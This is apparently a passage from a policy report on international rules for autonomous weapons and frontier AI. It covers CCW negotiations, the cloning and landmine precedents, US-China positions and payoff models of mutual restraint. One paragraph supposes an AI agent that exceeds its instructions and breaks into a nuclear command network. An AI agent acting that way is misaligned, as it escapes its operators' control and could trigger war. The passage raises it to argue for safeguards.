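Much of the dispute concerns meaningful human control, a phrase campaigners introduced in 2013. Suppose an officer sends out a drone with orders to destroy any tank it finds in a certain square kilometre over the next thirty minutes. The officer has chosen the type of target, the place and the time, but not the particular tank. Some would call that meaningful human control, while others would say the officer must see each target before the drone attacks it.

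By March 2026 more than 70 states supported either "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as a binding standard, according to Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The standard would apply from a weapon's design to its use. The United States rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

In its 2024 submission to the UN, the United States distinguished between control and judgement. An operator who automatically presses a button to approve every strike that a computer recommends has full control over the weapon but exercises hardly any judgement. Automation can also give the operator more time to think by taking over simple tasks. The submission also mentions a US Air Force system that does what pilots want by taking control away from them when their plane is about to hit the ground.

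These are good objections to the word "control", but the American alternative is no easier to test. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the submission describes "appropriate" as a flexible term that sets no fixed level. An outside inspector could not identify a violation of that standard, and human control would be hard to verify even under a precise rule.

### The case against a treaty

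The United States argues in its submission that the laws of war already prohibit the worst uses of autonomous weapons. Commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. These duties fall on people, so a machine doesn't have to understand the law. A state remains responsible for what its armed forces do with any weapon, and automatic logs could make attacks easier to investigate.

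Some autonomous weapons, such as the American Phalanx and Patriot systems, have been in service for decades without much controversy. They can shoot down incoming missiles faster than a human gunner could. According to the submission, a ban might keep armies from adopting "smart" weapons and leave them with "dumb" ones that kill more civilians.

The United States has its own rules instead of a treaty, and these require senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. The United States, Australia, Britain, Japan and others have also proposed draft articles that would forbid autonomous weapons designed to target civilians, to cause excessive civilian harm in every attack, or to make attacks for which no commander is responsible. Weapons of the first two kinds would be unlawful anyway, so the draft would mostly clarify existing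 law.

In a paper for the November 2026 conference, the United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding text. According to Actualno's *„Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре“* ("A machine must not decide whether a person dies", 2026), a Bulgarian article based on Newsweek's reporting, the United States argues that states could adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty as technology changes. It also argues that such rules would avoid separate legal regimes for countries that had ratified a treaty and those that had not, and that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious, the two grounds on which the CCW restricts weapons.

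Israel argued in 2024 that international law does not require "human control" over weapons, and that control is "not an end in and of itself". In its view, control may help an army obey the law in some situations, but other things may help more. Israel also objects to judging a weapon by its capabilities alone, since a system that would be reckless to use in a city might be lawful against warships on an empty sea.

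Russia agrees that humans must remain responsible for lethal force but believes each state should decide how they exercise control. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) lists the measures Russia considers sufficient, such as limits on targets, area and time, realistic testing, trained operators and a way to switch the weapon off. Russia also argues that machines don't get tired or frightened and may therefore make fewer mistakes. According to the UN's record of a 2023 debate, Russia opposes both a binding treaty and a moratorium.

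### The case for a treaty

The ICRC doubts that machines can apply the existing law in a real battle. That law forbids attacking an enemy who is wounded or surrendering. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that an autonomous weapon can't interpret such situations as a person would. A soldier who raises both arms might be giving up or lifting a rocket launcher, and telling which can depend on knowing what happened a few seconds earlier.

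The ICRC also objects that the user of an autonomous weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when or where. It would therefore ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict. It would restrict the rest, for instance by limiting their targets to military objectives. A Phalanx that shoots down missiles at sea could remain legal under these rules, which answers part of the American objection.

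Campaigners add that an autonomous weapon could let everyone avoid blame for an unlawful killing. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warns of this and of algorithmic bias. Campaigners also fear that the technology will spread to terrorists and repressive police forces. A government might, for example, program a swarm of drones to attack everyone carrying a protest sign.

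Evidence from recent wars doesn't fully support either side. According to the Lieber Institute, Israeli officers in Gaza reportedly spent as little as twenty seconds on each target suggested by Lavender, an AI system with a reported error rate of 10 percent. This is strong evidence against relying on flexible standards of human judgement, but it also suggests that requiring a human to approve each target may achieve little.

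In Ukraine, short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025. Some Russian drones trail a fibre-optic cable that gives their operators uninterrupted control until impact, and Russian forces have used them to hunt civilians. Human control doesn't protect people from an operator who wants to kill them. Russia's conduct also undermines its argument that existing law is enough, since the law already forbids these attacks.

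### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

In September 2026 the expert group finished a report that could serve as the basis for a treaty. It describes autonomous weapons and affirms that compliance with the law requires human judgement and control. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, weakened the report. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, or whether their behaviour is predictable, reliable and traceable, which an engineer could test before a weapon entered service.

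By then 76 states wanted to begin negotiations, including 70 members of the CCW, a majority of its membership. In October, 163 states voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026). At the review conference in November, nearly 100 countries pushed for quick agreement on binding rules, according to Mother Jones.

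Sources disagree about the positions of France and Germany. WGCU lists both among the countries calling for a strict timetable for binding rules. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* ("The killer robots are already here"), which relays a report in The Guardian, lists them among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. The Antena 3 article also reports that China, Iran and Ukraine supported a new protocol or were open to one.

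Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. No other state backed the demand. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed mandate then changed. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the successive drafts show what the majority gave up.

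| Stage of the talks | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Later that night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
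| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Americans, unlike the Russians, had looked for a text everyone could accept. But the United States also got most of what it wanted, since the mandate does not require binding rules.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement". *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the experts may still recommend a binding protocol. The mandate is also slightly stronger than the 2023 one, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). States are now supposed to produce the instrument itself. The conference president, Julien Thöni, expects the next two years to clarify which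 weapons the laws of war prohibit and which they only regulate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

Still, moving from "elements of an instrument" to "an instrument" is very slow progress after twelve years. Any member can block the text in 2028, as Russia blocked the word "negotiate" in 2026.

### The declaration on human cloning

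A majority can avoid a veto by settling for a non-binding text, as the General Assembly did with human cloning. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning to create a baby, a practice almost every government opposed. The United States and others insisted that the treaty also ban cloning embryos for medical research, but Britain, China and other countries that allowed such research refused.

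In 2003 a UN committee voted by 80 to 79 to put off a decision on a treaty on human cloning. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a declaration instead of a treaty, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". A government that considers research on cloned embryos compatible with human dignity can therefore allow it.

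Britain continued to license the research. In 2013 scientists in Oregon produced stem cells from cloned human embryos, although the United States had voted for the declaration. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned baby, but the declaration probably had little to do with that. Dozens of countries have their own laws against cloning people, cloned animals often die young or have serious defects, and few people want to be cloned.

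Nearly everyone opposed reproductive cloning, but opponents of research cloning helped prevent a binding ban on it by insisting that the ban cover both. Governments negotiating AI red lines could make the same mistake if they refuse to separate a widely supported prohibition from a disputed one.

### What separates the four cases

| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Autonomous weapons | Human cloning |
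|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed line | Designed to blind permanently | Set off by a person's presence or contact | Too little human control, with no agreed measure | Babies only, or research as well |
| Value to those who would give it up | Low | Moderate, and high for some countries near Russia | High and rising | Low for births, high for research |
| Harm people could see | A specific, incurable injury | Thousands of victims a year | Drone casualties, but disputed autonomy | Almost none |
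| How states decided | Consensus | Two-thirds majority if needed | Consensus | Simple majority |
| Result | Binding ban | Binding ban without the largest powers | Talks until 2028 | Non-binding declaration |

The main reason is probably military value. In the 1990s, a study of past wars commissioned by the ICRC found little evidence that anti-personnel mines had decided the outcome, and several retired American generals supported a ban. Autonomy, by contrast, is becoming more useful. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, so many drones in Ukraine have software that takes over for the last 500 metres of the flight.

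These drones also show why autonomous weapons are hard to define. A person usually picks the target before the software takes over and completes the attack. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft by the expert group, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage" a target. A drone that only completes the attack arguably falls outside that description. This may be why the ICRC says that autonomous weapons are already a reality, while experts cited by IBTimes UK say there is no evidence yet that fully autonomous lethal weapons are in use.

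The nature of the harm also matters. A blinding laser causes the same terrible injury whoever fires it. An autonomous drone may carry the same explosive as a remotely controlled one, and so cause the same injuries. Opponents of a ban can therefore argue that the problem is how an army uses the weapon, not the weapon itself.

On these criteria, a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons should be easier to agree on than a ban on autonomous weapons. It covers a single decision, no army depends on the practice, and the United States and China have already made a joint statement about it.

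### Could another forum do better?

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2022) proposes two ways to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. A group of states could organise its own negotiations, as Canada did for landmines and Norway did for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Or the UN General Assembly could start the talks, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed country has joined.

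The Arms Trade Treaty is a more encouraging precedent. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a UN conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later with only those three voting against. China abstained but joined in 2020. If one or two states vetoed a good text on autonomous weapons in 2028, its supporters could also take it to the General Assembly, so the next two years of talks could still lead to a treaty.

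The United States, Russia and Israel all warn that a second forum alongside the CCW would split the debate and produce conflicting rules. This argument suits countries that can veto decisions in the CCW, but it has some merit. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a statement by the Netherlands' disarmament ambassador, argues for staying in the CCW because it includes all the major military powers, unlike some other weapons treaties. Rules that those powers accepted would cover far more of the weapons than rules made without them.

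But a consensus text can also be too weak to be worth having. At the talks in September 2025, Austria warned that a poor definition could damage the debate "for decades or even centuries", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The United States replied that states needed both quality and consensus. The report points out that when states had to choose between the two over landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, they left the consensus forum.

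A treaty on autonomous weapons that the main producers did not join would probably influence them less than the Mine Ban Treaty influenced mine producers outside it. A factory that makes anti-personnel mines has no use without customers. Autonomous drones use cameras, chips and software that also have civilian uses, so drone makers would still find suppliers. However, members could refuse to buy or host the weapons and forbid their own companies to build them. A refusal to host them would matter to the United States, which often needs its allies' bases.

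Such a treaty would have a better chance if it began with autonomous weapons that target people and left out missile defences, much as the Mine Ban Treaty left out anti-vehicle mines. Countries that fear an invasion might still refuse to sign. The five that have just left the Mine Ban Treaty would be hard to persuade, since an autonomous drone could do much of what they now want mines to do.

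## Do the United States and China have to take part?

The landmine ban did some good even though the countries with the largest armies did not join, because it took away most of the mine makers' customers. Limits on frontier AI depend much more on the United States and China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the UN's scientific panel that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. A training limit that neither country accepted would cover roughly a tenth of that power.

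### What the governments want

The US government opposes international control of AI on principle. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator". He wants elected representatives to regulate AI for their own people and advised other countries to do the same. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he supports international dialogue and pointed to American work on testing new models and coordinating repairs of software flaws. The government gets up to 30 days of access to examine frontier models before their release under a voluntary scheme Trump introduced in June.

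Kratsios has a point, since voters can't remove an international regulator. His objection is weaker against a treaty, which the US Senate would have to approve by a two-thirds majority. Trump gave a different reason the day before, when he told the General Assembly that whoever wins the AI race "wins" and that the United States leads China "by a lot".

China presents itself as the defender of shared rules. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that AI should not become the "rich countries' and rich people's game", and accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. China is also founding a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. Chinese officials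 describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which is very different from an inspection body.

The leaders who joined Finland and Norway's call want to explore a UN institution instead. Others would align countries gradually by having governments agree on technical standards, write them into national law and buy only AI systems that meet them. Trager's proposed standards body fits this approach. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Security Council for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

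Gradual alignment needs no treaty, but government purchasing can also work against red lines. According to Tanner and colleagues, Trump signed a memorandum in June ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

### The vote in the Second Committee

In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to set up the scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Fifteen months later, its Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, passed a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports 42 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47, but gives the same number for a trade resolution that day, so it may have the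 wrong figure for one of them.

China, India, Brazil and Egypt voted in favour, according to the Russian news site Nakanune. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada voted against. As of 5 December, no result had been reported from the full Assembly, which is due to take up the draft this month.

The vote, with 79 countries in favor and 57 against, is better evidence of distrust over who runs the process than of a split over red lines. The draft prohibits nothing and excludes military AI. It affirms the UN's role in discussing AI, opposes a monopoly by a few countries and companies, and calls for wider access for developing countries. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before the substantive talks had begun. Canada called its objections mainly procedural. Norway voted no two months after its prime minister had launched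 the call for a UN institution. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no guaranteed money to attend the next round of the dialogue.

An earlier vote is more relevant to red lines. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The nine opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain and France, but not China.

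A year earlier, Biden had agreed with Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The change of president may explain some of the difference, and so may the wording, since a command system includes radars, radios and much else besides the final decision. Four of the five official nuclear powers still rejected a version of the red line that looks easiest to agree on.

### Objections to red lines

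Some critics think red lines are too vague to restrain anyone. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai worries that the United States and China could both promise "meaningful human control" and use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Jiang proposes a shared definition, which is the right solution for any red line that drafters can define. But when states disagree about the rule, they can argue about a definition for years, as they have in twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons.

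Another objection is that strict rules favour the companies and countries already ahead. If a laboratory trial cost $5 million, it would take 0.05% of revenue from a developer earning $10 billion, but half from a start-up earning $10 million. Governments can avoid most of this disparity by paying for the trials or testing only the most capable models, which few start-ups train.

The objection is harder to answer when it concerns countries. A freeze on all frontier development would preserve the American lead, so Salib's argument that China won't accept permanent second place applies. A cap on capability would shrink that lead, because the United States would have to stop at the cap while others caught up. Drafters must choose between the two, and either choice gives one of the two powers a reason to refuse.

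Critics also say that red lines target the wrong risks. Trump has mocked warnings that AI could "kill us all". Many governments complain, more practically, that they have too little AI. The UN's first global dialogue, in July 2026, drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

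A red line on AI help with biological weapons wouldn't stop Zambia from building a data centre, so red lines rarely conflict with a country's efforts to develop AI. But diplomats have limited time, and a government with no frontier developer gets little from a ban it was never going to break. It may therefore want the kind of help the Montreal Protocol's fund provided.

### Is mutual restraint rational?

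A payoff table shows what Martin and Kelly's case for mutual restraint requires. The numbers are invented, and each cell lists the American payoff first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **United States races** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back too and 8 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 4 by racing and nothing by holding back. China faces the same payoffs. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, but each does better by racing if it expects the other to race.

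Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that the AI competition is a stag hunt. Part of the reward for cooperating is avoiding mistakes, such as a spiral of escalation in which each side overestimates the threat from the other.

How confident would the United States have to be? If *p* is the probability that China holds back, restraint pays when:

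10p > 8p + 4(1 − p)

This is true when *p* is above two-thirds. A president who thought there was a 60 percent chance that China would keep its word would race, despite preferring the deal. Wagman (2026) also argues, in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained. That confidence can come from inspections, so the two governments don't have to trust each other.

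### If one side expects a decisive lead

Suppose American leaders believe that racing while China holds back would give them a decisive lead worth 15. They will then prefer to race whatever China does. China's payoffs haven't changed, but it can predict the American choice and will race as well. The American belief is therefore enough to leave both countries with 4.

If both countries valued the lead at 15, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Building a bomb lowers a country's payoff by 1, and a country that has the only bomb can take 2 from its rival. Each country is better off building a bomb whether or not the other does, so both build one and reach a standoff that leaves each 1 worse off than if neither had built. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts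 from a one-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the two countries sabotage each other.

A leader who expected to win even an open race might value it at 12, more than the 10 from mutual restraint. No inspection regime would make a deal attractive to that leader. Trump's remarks about winning sound closer to this case than to the stag hunt.

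However, Patell and Guest (2026) warn in *Demonstrating Restraint* that rivals who fear American AI enough may become more likely to take extreme preventive action against the United States. Suppose racing alone carries a 20 percent chance of an attack that would leave the United States with a payoff of −20. The expected value of racing alone then falls from 15 to 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 20 = 8, and holding back is again the best response to China's restraint. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could lower the risk of attack by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival.

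Researchers disagree about whether a close race favors an agreement. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer two powers are, because both would get transformative AI at about the same time, which would preserve the balance of power. *IAEA Solution* (2022) models a different bargain, in which countries share some technology in return for restraint on the most dangerous kinds, and finds that it works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.

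Chinese leaders may not expect the catastrophe in the table. Kyle Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that Chinese companies have less computing power and think runaway self-improvement is still far off. Policymakers seem to agree, and worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, dependence on chatbots and social unrest. If they see no crisis coming, a slowdown would mean giving up growth for little in return. Chan sees limited signs that this is changing, especially over cyberattacks.

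### If cheating is hard to detect

The payoff table covers a single choice, but the two countries would face the same choice every year. Suppose the payoffs are annual, and a country that cheats in secret gets 15 a year until the other finds out, after which both race and get 4. Let δ be the chance that the race is still undecided a year later, and count only the payoffs until it ends. Honesty then pays if the yearly chance of detection is at least:

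(15 − 10)(1 − δ) / [δ(10 − 4)]

| Chance that the race is still open next year | Detection needed each year |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 70% | 36% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 40% | Even certain detection is too little |

Even fairly poor inspections would be enough to deter cheating while both governments think the end of the AI race is many years away. Once they think it is close, even perfect inspections would not, because too little time would remain to punish a cheat. These figures leave out any lasting benefit to the winner, which would make cheating more tempting.

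RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* reaches a similar result with a more elaborate model of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In the model, each country first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry, then repeatedly chooses whether to comply, race openly or cheat. Verification becomes less effective as AGI appears imminent. Fear of a shared catastrophe prevents some cheating, but not by a country that simply wants to reach AGI first.

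RAND adds that a government can't prove its companies are complying if it doesn't know what they are doing, a condition the simple table leaves out. On this view, the American preference for national regulation is compatible with a later agreement if the regulation includes measures such as registers of computing power and inspections of data centres. Voluntary access for 30 days is not nearly enough. According to Chan, China already makes developers register most new public AI models and pass tests before release, though those rules are mainly about content and social stability.

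Martin and Kelly's conclusion is therefore right only if both governments value mutual restraint above a lead and each is fairly sure of catching the other's violations in time. Catching violations is partly a technical problem. Whether the governments value restraint more depends on what their two leaders believe, and at least one of them says publicly that a lead matters more.

### What the two powers could do together

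A narrower agreement wouldn't require either country to slow down. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The Straits Times article *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals that two participants published in September 2026.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare.

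The proposals respond to a plausible accident in which an AI agent malfunctions or exceeds its instructions and gets into a nuclear command network. The country under attack may have minutes to decide whether its rival ordered the intrusion.

One advantage of a ban on such attacks over a training cap is that the victim might detect a violation on its own network. But the victim can't see whether a person approved the attack. A simpler rule would ban all cyberattacks on nuclear command systems and hold each state responsible for its AI agents, whether or not a person approved the attack. Investigators would still have to trace the attack to a country, and both governments might be reluctant to give up a military option.

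Jiang also wants a military hotline so that one government could tell the other that an AI operation was accidental or still under investigation. The existing hotline is a poor precedent, because Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. An automated exchange of cyberattacks could be over in minutes. A hotline for AI would therefore need officers on both sides with permission to answer at once, and perhaps a standard first message they could send without admitting anything.

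Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. The civilian channel for AI incidents that the two countries discussed in September was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Officials had mostly been contacting each other directly. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to create some common safety mechanisms, the Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported. China's account of the meeting doesn't describe any, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

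These steps are still worth taking. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* considers incident notification the most feasible form of cooperation, since neither country wants an accident to start a war. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* similarly says of the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons that both countries already wanted to keep AI out of the decision to use them, and negotiated only when and how to announce this.

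The method can publicly record restraint that each country would have practised anyway, which makes it slightly harder for either to change course. But it is not enough to make either country give up something it values.

### What a coalition could do without them

A coalition of other countries would have AI developers' customers, evaluators and important parts of the chip supply chain. The customers are probably the most useful. If they provided $15 billion of a developer's $50 billion in revenue, the developer would rather spend $1 billion on independent tests than lose those sales. But it would give them up if the rule made it stop a project it expected to be worth far more, so market access is better suited to enforcing safety tests than to slowing development.

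Countries in such a coalition may also depend on American models. In June 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic to disable its newest models. If a coalition threatened to close its markets, the United States might cut off the supply of models first, and countries with no comparable model of their own would quickly feel the loss.

Cutting off the supply of chips looks like a stronger threat. If the Netherlands stopped selling chip-making machines and Taiwan stopped selling chips, developers in the United States and China would eventually run short.

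Supplier countries are very unlikely to cut off supplies against American wishes. Japan and South Korea helped found Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of chips and minerals, and the Netherlands and the EU joined in June 2026. Taiwan has endorsed its principles. In November, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom were among nine partners that promised the United States they would cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology (VOA). If suppliers cut off only China, they would be siding with the United States in the AI race.

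Trump has also said he will stop American companies from building data centres abroad, though he admitted he hadn't yet discussed it with advisers. If he stops them, fewer of the world's chips will be on territory where a coalition could inspect them.

The coalition's reach would vary a good deal from one red line to another.

| Red line | What a coalition could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
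| Releasing a model that fails a safety test | Keep the model off its markets | Use inside the company, and open weights that anyone can download |
| Training above a compute cap | Enforce the cap on its own territory | About nine-tenths of the largest AI supercomputers' power |
| Automating AI research beyond a limit | Inspect its own developers | Nearly all the leading developers |
| Mass surveillance | Forbid it to its own agencies and refuse to sell the tools | American and Chinese agencies |
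| AI control of nuclear launch | Bind Britain and France, if they joined | The American, Chinese and Russian arsenals |

The coalition can restrict surveillance and other uses of AI within its members' own borders without waiting for any other country. Limits on training and research do require the United States and China, because the coalition has few developers of its own and stopping them would hardly reduce the danger.

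A coalition of other countries could still make a later agreement between the United States and China easier. RAND finds that whether restraint is possible depends on the rival with more to lose from transparency, and recommends technical assistance and shared monitoring platforms to reduce what that rival would lose. A coalition could fund secure hardware for inspections, test it in its own data centres, and offer to host the neutral data centre that American and Chinese inspectors would need. Its evaluators could agree on common tests before the UN dialogue meets again, in New York in May 2027. None of this requires permission from either power, but most of it takes years, so it would have to begin well before the two were ready to negotiate.
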